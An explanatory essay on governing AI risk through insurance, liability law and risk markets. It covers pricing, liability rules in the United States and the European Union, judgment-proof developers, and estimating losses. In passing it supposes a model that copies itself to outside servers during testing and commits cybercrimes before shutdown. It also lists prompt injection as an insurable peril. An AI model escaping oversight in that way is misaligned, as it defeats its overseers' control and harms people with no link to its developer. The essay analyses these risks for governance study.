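# Insurance and Risk Markets as a Way to Govern AI Risk Without Settling Value Alignment

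## The proposal and the terms it uses

Insurance is a contract in which one party agrees to cover another's possible losses in return for a fee. Some lawyers, economists and entrepreneurs have proposed using it, along with related financial contracts, to govern the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Under this proposal, the law makes someone liable for harm, analysts divide the risk into measurable parts, and insurers and investors price each part, so that a company running a more dangerous system pays more. Nobody has to agree beforehand on what AI systems should value. Critics reply that the scheme can't cover the worst risks, because nobody can compute their probability, because there isn't enough capital to cover the losses, or because nobody would be left alive to pay.

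The proposal concerns two kinds of company. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose models. Deployers are businesses that use an AI system in their own products or operations.

### How insurance works

Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. A single firm will probably lose nothing in a given year, but a loss could bankrupt it. An insurer that covers all 1,000 can expect about ten losses a year, or $10 million, and if the losses are independent, the number will fall between 4 and 16 in roughly 96 years out of 100. Pooling makes the yearly total predictable enough to treat almost as a running cost. Each firm pays a premium equal to its expected loss ($10,000 here) plus loadings for the insurer's expenses, capital and uncertainty.

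Insurers call losses correlated when they are not independent, as when all 1,000 firms use the same AI model and one fault in it would hit them all. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it now comes as a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion at once. An insurer with less than $1 billion in reserve could not then pay every claim.

A policy's limit is the most that the insurer will pay, and an exclusion is wording that removes a named cause or type of loss. Many older business policies neither name AI nor exclude it, and the resulting protection is called silent cover. This protection may not last. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed that year to exclude AI losses, and the specialist policies that do name AI have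 maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Policyholders have less reason to take care once an insurer bears their losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Another problem, adverse selection, arises when an insurer cannot tell careful companies from reckless ones and has to charge both the same. That price attracts reckless companies and puts off careful ones, so the insurer ends up with the worst risks. Insurers respond by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, charging less for safer practices, auditing, making a safety standard a condition of cover, and refusing claims from customers who broke the terms. Cristian Trout, a researcher at a company in the AI insurance business, treats such tools as a form of private regulation (Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). Insurance works as a regulator only if these tools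 prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this balance the net regulatory effect.

### What a risk market adds

An ordinary insurance policy is a private contract between two parties, while in a risk market investors can buy and sell the promise to pay. The standard example is the catastrophe bond, which gives investors extra interest in exchange for the risk of losing their principal if a defined disaster occurs.

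The price of such a contract indicates how likely investors think the disaster is. For example, a one-year bond might cost $100 and become worthless if the disaster happens, with investors demanding $105 back if it does not. Ignoring ordinary interest, they break even at the probability p for which (1 − p) × 105 = 100, so p is about 4.8%. Investors also want to earn something for bearing the risk, so their actual estimate is probably lower. Still, the price gives the public a figure that investors have staked money on and that changes in response to news.

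However, a price can reflect only what traders know. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that the checks investors make before they invest help to price a company accurately, but that AI companies currently disclose too little, in too many different forms, for those checks to work well. Most of their practical advice is therefore about standardising disclosure of information such as how much computing power goes to safety work or how often adversarial tests succeed.

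### The two parts of value alignment

Value alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people want. The technical part is getting the system to do what its designers intended, and the normative part is deciding whose values it should serve. These are separate problems, since a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still serve values that half the public rejects.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, contrast safety standards for steam boilers with standards for bias in hiring software. Boilers on nineteenth-century riverboats sometimes exploded, and a private institute drew up safety standards for them in 1836. The goal of preventing explosions was not in dispute. An international standards body has published statistical measures of bias, but people disagree about which differences between groups are unfair. In other areas, societies leave that question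 to legislatures, regulators and courts, and Hadfield and Clark think it unreasonable to expect a consensus on it.

Insurance does not remove the technical part of alignment. An insurer cares whether a system behaves as intended, because misbehaviour leads to claims. The proposal is meant to work without prior agreement on the normative part, since the insurer has to predict what a court will award but can stay neutral on who deserves to win. The hiring example suggests a difficulty, because a court that awards damages for biased hiring has taken a view on fairness, and the premium reflects that view.

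### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the proposal needs four things to be true.

1. Liability: the law can turn harms into money claims on identifiable parties.
2. Measurement: the risk divides into parts whose frequency and severity someone can measure.
3. Capital: enough capital exists to back the price that results.
4. Conduct: the price and the policy terms change what companies do.

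If all four hold, a company that creates danger pays for it in advance and has a reason to create less. House fires are the easy case because the owner of a burnt house has a definite loss, fires are common enough to count, a well-run insurer can pay for a bad year, and a discount for brick houses encourages people to build them. Moreira Tomei and colleagues give a modern example of the last point. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, owners put on new roofs and accepted higher deductibles (the share of a loss that the owner pays) to get better rates.

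The objection is that the argument needs every one of these premises, and that some catastrophic AI risks violate at least one. An AI system that killed most people would leave no working court to hear the claims, so the liability premise fails. An event with no precedent has no measured frequency. Some writers loosely call such a risk undecidable, meaning that no defensible probability exists for it; strictly, the word describes a question that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. The capital premise could fail because the losses could be more than insurers can pay. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, and experts count help in making biological weapons among the dangers of frontier AI. The conduct premise fails if the insurer cannot see what the developer is doing.

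For over forty years, insurers have judged new risks against nine criteria known as the Berliner framework. CSIS finds that generative AI fails three of them outright: maximum possible loss, loss frequency, and information asymmetry (the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer). These three correspond rather closely to the capital, measurement and conduct premises. The finding covers generative AI as businesses use it today, which falls well short of the extreme cases.

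### Who holds what

Moreira Tomei and colleagues take the broadest view among the proponents. They discuss four mechanisms, namely insurance, auditing, the standards that large buyers impose on suppliers, and investors' due diligence, and they state plainly that they do not claim market forces alone can protect society. None of the three lists an insurance firm as an affiliation. Their account of how an investor weighs AI risk rests on a formula for risk-adjusted value:

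RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return on an AI project, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely the outcomes vary), and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. A project with an expected return of $10 million, a standard deviation of $8 million and a λ of 0.5 is worth 10 − 0.5 × 8 = $6 million to that investor. If the standard deviation doubles, the value falls to $2 million. A developer that can show its system is more predictable therefore becomes worth more to the investor even if its expected return stays the same, and market governance relies on this incentive.

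The formula also shows where the lever stops working. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that X is the private return, which leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. If the same project does $20 million of damage to strangers who have no legal claim, the calculation does not change. A legal claim would add the damage to the calculation, but only up to the value of what the company owns. Beyond that point the company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay what it owes, so it has no financial reason to care about the excess. Moreira Tomei and colleagues add that the standard deviation may miss fines and lawsuits, and that λ tends to be low when investors are excited about AI.

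The paper then makes λ depend on how little the investor knows: λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I), where I is the information gap between the company and outsiders, λ₀ is the investor's caution when there is no gap, and s is the investor's reaction to ignorance. Ignorance makes investors more cautious if s is positive and bolder if s is negative. The paper plots both curves, with s at 0.5 and −0.5. At an information gap of 1, the project above would be worth about $3.4 million to an investor with the positive s and $7.6 million to one with the negative s, even though the underlying risk is the same. The paper does not estimate s from data, so the example offers a reason to want disclosure, not evidence of how investors in AI behave.

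One of their case studies seems weaker than they suggest. They write that investor pressure pushed BP towards better disclosure and safer operations after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. By then, 4.9 million barrels of oil had gone into the Gulf of Mexico and BP had lost 55% of its market value. Investor pressure that comes after a disaster is useful only if the company and the world survive the disaster.

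Trout, Dattani and Kvist make a more specific case for insurers as private overseers in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They argue that an insurer profits from estimating risk accurately and then reducing it, and that it can adapt faster than a legislature. Their examples are the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged brick construction and improved firefighters' equipment; the laboratory that insurers funded to test electrical products; and the crash-testing institute that car insurers set up in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted.

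They see the same pattern beginning in AI. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims over the output of its AI tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. Smaller vendors cannot make such a promise credible alone, so they buy insurance to win contracts and have to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Trout adds that an insurer of several AI developers would gain from safety research that no single developer has enough reason to fund. Similarly, a fireproof house also protects the houses next door, which benefits an insurer that covers the whole street but not the owner of the fireproof house.

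Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers. Trout works there, so all three have a stake in the conclusion, although Trout says that he finished the research behind his 2026 article before joining and that the company did not pay for it. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's framework, AIUC-1, adds auditable rules for AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) to existing government and industry standards. Flo and Rudolf, who had no company to promote, reached a similar view of the incentives in *Investigating an insurance-for-AI startup*. They spent a month on the idea, spoke to 15 people in the insurance industry and interviewed 20 potential customers. They decided not to pursue it but still thought that somebody should.

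Regulatory markets are an earlier, related idea that Clark and Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed in the later paper. A government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it, and every company in the field must hire one. The regulators compete on cost and convenience but not on how well they protect the public, since any that misses the government's target risks losing its licence. Hadfield and Clark apply this to biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed firm to try to extract dangerous help from their models, and a public panel of experts would judge whether the firm's methods justify high confidence.

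Unlike the insurance proponents, Hadfield and Clark keep the normative question and leave it to elected governments. A private regulator in their model risks losing its licence, whereas an insurer risks its own money, and the model has no built-in payment to victims. They admit that competition may fail where only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, a condition that frontier AI comes close to meeting. Clark works at Anthropic. The idea has had some influence. Dean Ball counts it among the main inspirations for his own plan (Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*), and California has passed a law, SB 813, that sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems. Senator McNerney's office describes that framework as voluntary, so it lacks the duty to buy on which Hadfield and Clark's market depends.

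The two camps are closer than the opening exchange suggests. The critics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout quotes, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make firms safer. Trout agrees with them that insurance needs help from public policy, concedes that insurers do not want to cover AI catastrophes, and wants government to backstop the largest losses. He also admits, with Dattani and Kvist, that nobody yet has good risk models for frontier systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers cover with limits in the billions achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It sets aside weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI as needing purpose-built instruments and perhaps government support. The leading proponents therefore accept that ordinary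 insurance cannot cover every AI risk. The dispute is over how large the uninsurable part is and what should govern it, and there is wide room for disagreement because a loss on the scale of the pandemic would be a thousand or more times larger than cover in the billions.

### When a risk counts as governable

Selling policies is not the same as governing a risk, so the word needs a definition. A risk is governable by these means to the extent that it passes four tests:

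1. The price reflects the expected harm.
2. The party in control of the system responds to the price.
3. Victims get paid.
4. Someone has identified whatever is left over and assigned it to a party that will deal with it.

A risk can pass one test and fail another. A state fund financed from general taxes could pay every victim while giving the developer no reason to change anything. An insurer could price the risk accurately but charge a deployer that has no access to the model and cannot make it safer. An insurer that excludes AI catastrophes fails the last test because it has identified a remainder but assigned it to nobody, so the loss will fall on whoever happens to be affected. Silent cover assigns the loss to an insurer that has not identified it, has charged nothing for it, and may not have the money when the claim arrives.

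## Deciding who must pay, and for which harms

If no court would make a developer pay for a certain kind of harm, the developer has no reason to buy liability insurance against it, and no insurer has a reason to inspect the developer's work for that danger. Trout, who works in the AI insurance business, concludes that regulation by insurance can reach only as far as liability law does. Where liability law does apply, insurance matters a great deal, because by some estimates he cites, liability insurers make 90% of all payments to victims of torts, the civil wrongs for which people can sue.

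Liability matters most when the victim is not a customer. Customers who can judge a product's safety will pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has a reason to take care even without lawsuits. Trout's review of the economics literature found that liability adds less in such cases, and sometimes nothing. He contrasts this with a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims had no dealings with the developer, so its main financial reason to protect them is the threat of a liability claim.

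### Negligence or strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes consider a company careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, though in product cases the victim usually must show that the product was defective.

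Suppose a medical chatbot injures about 100 people a year, at a cost of $1 million each. Under strict liability, the developer's insurer should expect $100 million in claims. If the rule is negligence and victims can prove carelessness in 30 cases, the insurer should expect $30 million in claims, and the other victims bear the remaining $70 million. The insurer then has to predict what courts will call reasonable as well as how often the chatbot fails. If it expects 30 successful claims and there are 45, claims exceed the forecast by half even though the chatbot is no more dangerous than the insurer thought.

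That guess is especially hard for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that experts agree on little about how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and testing. Under strict liability, the insurer doesn't have to make that guess. Under negligence, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability makes the developer pay for them, which gives it a reason to limit the use of a system that stays dangerous despite those precautions. Trout adds that no-fault rules leave companies less room to argue their way out of liability, which insurers have sometimes helped them do.

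The case for negligence is that it does not make a company pay for accidents nobody could sensibly have prevented. This is a serious advantage if the product also does a lot of good that the developer isn't paid for. In practice, negligence and strict liability differ less than their names suggest. Many American states consider a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, and a jury deciding that weighs much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

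### Developer, deployer or both

A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a bereavement discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented (aicentral newsletter, *The coverage gap*). There is a good argument for holding deployers like Air Canada liable, since they choose what a system does, who uses it and whether a person checks the output. But usually only the developer can fix a fault in the model itself.

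If deployers are liable, an insurer can sell many small policies and study each business, but the losses are correlated if those businesses share a model. If the developer is liable, the insurer has one very large customer and has to estimate the harm done across every business that uses the model.

Making both the developer and the deployer liable gives each a reason to take care, but it gives insurers more to estimate. Suppose a court awards a victim $10 million and puts 80% of the blame on a deployer that has gone bankrupt. In places where each defendant is liable for the whole sum, the developer's insurer pays $10 million instead of $2 million. The insurer therefore has to predict how courts will divide blame and whether the other defendants can pay. Both companies may also buy cover for the same loss, so customers pay for it twice.

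Channelling avoids this by directing all claims to one party and exempting the rest, as nuclear liability law does with the operators of power plants. Victims know whom to sue, one policy covers the loss, and the insurer needs to estimate only the total. Trout finds that insurance regulates best when liability is no-fault, exclusive to one party, or both. But the exempted companies lose a legal reason to be careful. If the law channelled every claim to the developer, a deployer could switch off safeguards and leave the developer to pay for the resulting harm. The developer would have to forbid this by contract and check that its customers complied, and its insurer would have to judge how well it did so.

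### American law in late 2026

In the United States, victims of AI harm mostly sue under ordinary state law, and courts have not settled how it applies to developers. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. On 1 December families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

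Whether a chatbot is a product matters because strict product liability applies only to products. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed in May 2025 but left that question open. The parties then settled. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, courts have not yet adopted any general theory of a developer's duty or of what makes a chatbot defective.

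OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has used a related defence against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, claiming that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). If courts widely accept such arguments, developers will owe little for harm that depends on a user's own decision, including much of the serious misuse that people fear from frontier AI.

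Plaintiffs may be able to win a negligence claim over software even when a court won't apply product liability. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to those features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* treats the verdict as a precedent for thousands of similar social media cases. A chatbot developer could face the same kind of claim, but the verdict concerned feeds, not AI conversations, so it is only indirect evidence of what a jury would decide.

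A separate line of cases concerns false AI output. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million over a false statement in an AI-written search summary that the state attorney general had sued the company. The company says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024. Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, sued Google in Delaware over AI statements that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026, according to *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog.

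The ruling is a small win. Delaware courts require only that the allegations be conceivable at that stage, and the claim that 2,843,917 people received false statements about Starbuck came from Google's own AI. In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia court had ruled against a defamation plaintiff after seeing evidence of how the reader took the false statement.

American law protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that this protection does not extend to AI output, because the AI company helps to create the text. A Munich court reached a similar conclusion under German law. It held that Google's AI summaries were Google's own statements and rejected the defence that readers could check the linked sources. The court's temporary injunction required Google to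 stop making the claims, but it did not set a sum that an insurer could use to estimate future damages.

State governments have also begun to sue. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, in the same week as five complaints from private plaintiffs (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states rely on consumer law and allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Consumer-law claims avoid the argument over what counts as a product. Insurance may not cover the resulting penalties, because many liability policies exclude fines.

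California, where many frontier developers are based, has moved away from liability in its AI legislation. Schwarcz and Wolff recount that Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which centred on liability, and a year later signed S.B. 53, which centres on reporting. The newer law limits penalties to $1 million for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so the maximum penalty for a $1 billion loss is 0.1% of the damage. Insurers of frontier developers currently have many allegations to study but very few judgments. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of the change because they think reports will produce the data that insurers lack.

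### European law in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product however a company supplies it, including over the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) sets out the details. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product may still be liable.

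Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. To make this proof easier, the directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. It also remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce, and for failing to supply a necessary safety update. It owes the same amount even if a hacker contributed to the damage.

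These rules make several of an insurer's estimates easier, but products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. The two regimes should therefore run side by side for a time, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). AI models complicate the division because developers keep changing them, and a substantial update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules.

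Countries also have to put the directive into national law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and the drafts in other countries differed in their interpretation. Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Countries also have some choice over the development risks defence, which excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have built it.

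Under the directive, only natural persons can sue, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A European company in Wolf River Electric's position could not use it to recover lost sales.

The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. The European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 during a drive to reduce regulation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Claims outside the product directive therefore depend largely on national law, and an insurer selling across Europe has to assess them country by country.

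The United Kingdom is considering a similar change. On 8 October 2026 its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, but it does not expect to issue a final report until late 2027.

### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

Even if courts resolved every doubt in the victims' favour, a developer could still be judgment-proof. A firm worth $50 billion with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm creates an expected harm of $1 billion a year. The victims can collect at most $50 billion, so the firm's expected liability is 0.1% of that, or $50 million a year.

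Now suppose a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would save society $500 million a year in expected harm, but save the firm only $25 million. A firm that looks only at its own finances would not take the precaution, even though doing so would make society as a whole $300 million a year better off.

Switching from strict liability to negligence helps only a little. Under the cost test for negligence, a firm that skips the precaution is careless, because the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents. A firm that takes it would owe nothing after an accident, so it saves its whole expected liability of $50 million, which is still far below the precaution's $200 million cost. For the precaution to pay for itself, the firm would need to have $400 billion at stake under strict liability, or $200 billion under negligence. Market value overstates that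 stake, because a company's shares would fall steeply after a disaster and victims could not collect the lost value.

Trout notes a small effect in the other direction, found by the economist Randolph Beard. If a firm goes bankrupt, it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety spending effectively costs slightly less than it appears to. In this example, the discount is 0.05% of $200 million, or $100,000 a year.

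The firm would not choose to buy $1 trillion of cover, because it would be paying to protect money it could never lose. Trout therefore argues that the law must require the purchase. With full cover and no loadings, the premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the firm would spend $200 million on the precaution to save $500 million in premiums.

| Whose costs | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly saving |
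|---|---|---|---|
| Society (expected harm) | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Uninsured firm, strict liability | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Uninsured firm, negligence | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Fully insured firm, insurer sees the precaution | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Fully insured firm, insurer cannot see it | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |

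*The figures leave out the $200 million cost of the precaution.*

Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance can work. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of the judgment-proof problem. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 research on oil and gas drilling, which found that an insurance requirement can improve outcomes. But drilling accidents are common enough for insurers to have experience with them, and the losses are far smaller than the one in this example.

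The last row of the table shows how a mandate could backfire. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm took the precaution, it charges $1 billion either way. The firm then loses even the weak $25 million incentive it had when uninsured.

A mandate also cannot create the capital needed to pay claims. Under strict liability, with the firm's own $50 billion still at risk above the policy limit, the firm would need at least $350 billion of cover before the precaution paid for itself. That is 7,000 times the largest specialist AI limit CSIS reported. An insurer that promised $350 billion without the capital to pay it would be judgment-proof too, and would have little reason to charge for losses beyond its own assets. Trout wants any mandate to focus on catastrophic risks and to bar pure captives. These are insurers owned by the company they insure, so the loss would stay with the same owner.

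The law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout reports conflicting advice from economic theory about this option. An asset requirement may work better if the firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, while insurance may work better if the firm mainly controls how bad the accident would be.

### Harms that produce no claim

Compulsory cover pays only for claims that the law recognises, and which harms it recognises is partly a judgment about values. Several kinds of harm from AI produce no claim, or a claim much smaller than the damage:

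- Losses spread thinly over many people. If false answers cost ten million people $5 each, the total is $50 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $5. A class action can combine such losses only if they are similar enough to prove together.
- Lawful harms. A translator who loses customers to a cheaper AI service has lost income, but ordinary competition gives her no right to sue.
- Harms that nobody traces to AI. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware. The victim may never learn that AI was involved and so would not think of suing the developer.
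- Harms with no claimant. People who are not yet born cannot sue over the world they will inherit, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no plaintiff.
- Disasters that nearly happened. After a near miss, the victims can claim for the damage done but not for the much larger damage that was narrowly avoided, and for this reason some writers propose adding punitive damages.

The harms AI causes already seem to differ from the harms people sue over. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings, found that misinformation dominates the incidents, while the lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. A plausible reason is that a copyright owner has a definite right and an identifiable work, whereas someone who believed a false answer may not be able to prove a loss or even know that the answer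 was false. The comparison is limited because a count of incidents does not measure how much damage each one did.

Insurance premiums leave out harms that victims cannot claim for. Suppose one AI system causes $10 million a year of harm that victims can sue over and $100 million that they cannot, while a rival system causes $12 million and $5 million. An insurer that forecasts claims perfectly will charge more for the rival, although it does less than a sixth as much total damage. The developer of the more harmful system could halve the $100 million and get no discount.

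## Breaking AI risk into parts that can be measured

A car insurer can forecast next year's crashes largely from last year's, because it covers many similar drivers and roads change slowly. An insurer of AI rarely has such a record. The system may be a few months old, and its developer may replace it before the policy ends. Analysts therefore split the risk into steps, estimate each one, and combine the estimates into an expected loss. This can give a reasonable figure for a kind of loss that nobody has yet suffered, but the figure can also be badly wrong even when every estimate is correct.

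### From cause to loss

Breaking AI risk into measurable parts starts with a list of perils, the causes of loss that an insurance policy might cover. MIT keeps a database of more than 1,700 AI risks from 65 frameworks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a list of 55 perils, mostly from catalogues that security specialists maintain.

A long list of risks makes double counting easy. Leung and colleagues list prompt injection (feeding an AI system instructions that its owner did not intend) separately from indirect prompt injection (hiding those instructions in a document or web page that the system reads). They say that, for insurance purposes, the two almost always occur together. An insurer that estimated the losses from each and added them would count many of the same losses twice.

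Insurers also need to settle what counts as AI. Policies have no standard definition, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. One policy form refers to systems that use "human-defined objectives", while another covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. A failure rate measured on systems that fit one definition may not hold for systems that fit the other.

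For each peril, the analyst then traces the chain of events from cause to loss. Suppose a company has an AI agent that carries out 2 million payment tasks a year. It makes a serious error in 1 task out of 10,000, an automatic checker misses 10% of those errors, and each missed error costs $30,000. The calculation is:

Expected loss = tasks × P(error) × P(missed | error) × cost per missed error

P(missed | error) is the probability that the checker misses an error the agent has made. The agent makes 200 serious errors a year, the checker misses 20 of them, and the expected loss is $600,000.

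Splitting the risk this way lets the insurer take each number from the best source. The number of tasks comes from the company's logs, the error rate from tests, and the cost of a wrong payment from the accounts department. The split also shows how much money safety work would save. Halving either the error rate or the miss rate saves $300,000 a year, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper to do.

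### When the parts depend on each other

The 10% miss rate is useful only if it applies to the errors this agent makes. Suppose the checker's vendor measured it by planting ordinary mistakes, such as wrong account numbers, and counting how many got through. But the checker runs on the same model as the agent, so it tends to misread the same invoices and misses 50% of the agent's own errors. That means 100 missed errors a year and an expected loss of $3 million, five times the original estimate.

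Both measured rates were correct. The agent makes an error in 1 task out of 10,000, and the checker misses 10% of ordinary mistakes. The estimate was wrong because it multiplied these rates as if the agent's errors and the checker's misses were unrelated.

The shared blind spots don't have to be very large to do this. If the checker always misses four-ninths of the agent's errors and misses 10% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 4/9 + (5/9 × 10%) = 50%.

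Ignoring dependence also makes extra safeguards look better than they are. Suppose the company adds a second checker that also misses 10% of ordinary mistakes. If all the failures were independent, only 1% of errors would get past both checkers, and the expected loss would fall by 90%, from $600,000 to $60,000. But if the second checker has the same blind spots as the first, it catches none of the four in nine errors that fall in them, and the expected loss falls by only 10%, from $3 million to $2.7 million.

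The cost per error can depend on the earlier steps too. Staff may also miss the errors that the checker misses and find them only months later, when the money is harder to recover. An average cost based on errors caught quickly would then be too low.

### Where the numbers come from

Past claims would be the best source, but very few are public. Leung and colleagues found that no insurer in their study had published a loss development triangle (a table showing how the claims from each year's policies grow as late claims arrive) for a specialist AI product. Two of the better-known specialists, Armilla and AIUC, had been selling AI policies for less than two years. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 but does not publish its losses in that much detail. Insurers therefore rely on incident databases, lawsuits, tests and expert judgment, each of which fits some links in the chain better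 than others.

**Incident databases.** In 2019, the insurance economist Martin Eling wrote in Brookings' *How insurance can mitigate AI risks* that there were no data or models for estimating the frequency or size of AI losses. By 2026 he could compare four databases of incidents and lawsuits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports that he found annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2%, depending on the database.

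Eling warns against reading these figures as actuarial loss estimates, because they also reflect wider use of AI, changes in reporting and changes in what the databases include. If reports rose by 62.2% in a year while use of AI doubled and reporting habits stayed the same, incidents per use would have fallen by about 19%. An insurer that raised its estimate for each customer by 62.2% would be moving it in the wrong direction.

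Eling also examined incidents in an OECD database. The rate of physical harm was more than twice as high in systems without human oversight as in fully supervised ones. An insurer might want to charge less for supervised systems on this basis, but the comparison does not show that supervision caused the difference, because unsupervised systems may do more dangerous work. Other labels are too common to help much with pricing. Accountability problems, for example, appear in 95.5% of the incidents.

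Better reporting would make these risks easier to measure. GovAI wants standardised records of near misses as well as harms. CSIS proposes a federal incident database modelled on the confidential reporting system in American aviation, and considers it the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on. In the agent example, a record of caught errors would be especially valuable. Under the original assumptions, the checker catches 180 errors for every 20 it misses, and those 180 help establish the error rate even though they cause almost no losses.

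Lawsuits can show how much a harm cost, which incident reports often leave out. American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS cites from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. But the number started from a small base, and not every lawsuit leads to a payout. GovAI points out that many cases settle privately and others finish months or years after the incident, so the public record is incomplete.

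RAND found that the incidents mostly involved misinformation, while the lawsuits mostly involved intellectual property. An analyst who multiplied the frequency of incidents by the average cost of lawsuits would therefore mostly be applying the cost of intellectual property disputes to cases of misinformation.

**Tests.** An insurer can also run the system many times and count its errors. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on such simulations. CSIS gives the example of Munich Re, which did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance.

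Tests work well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. An insurer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 tasks, because a system with that failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. For a rate of 1 in a million, the insurer needs about 3 million. Even then, the result applies only to the version tested and to tasks like those in the test.

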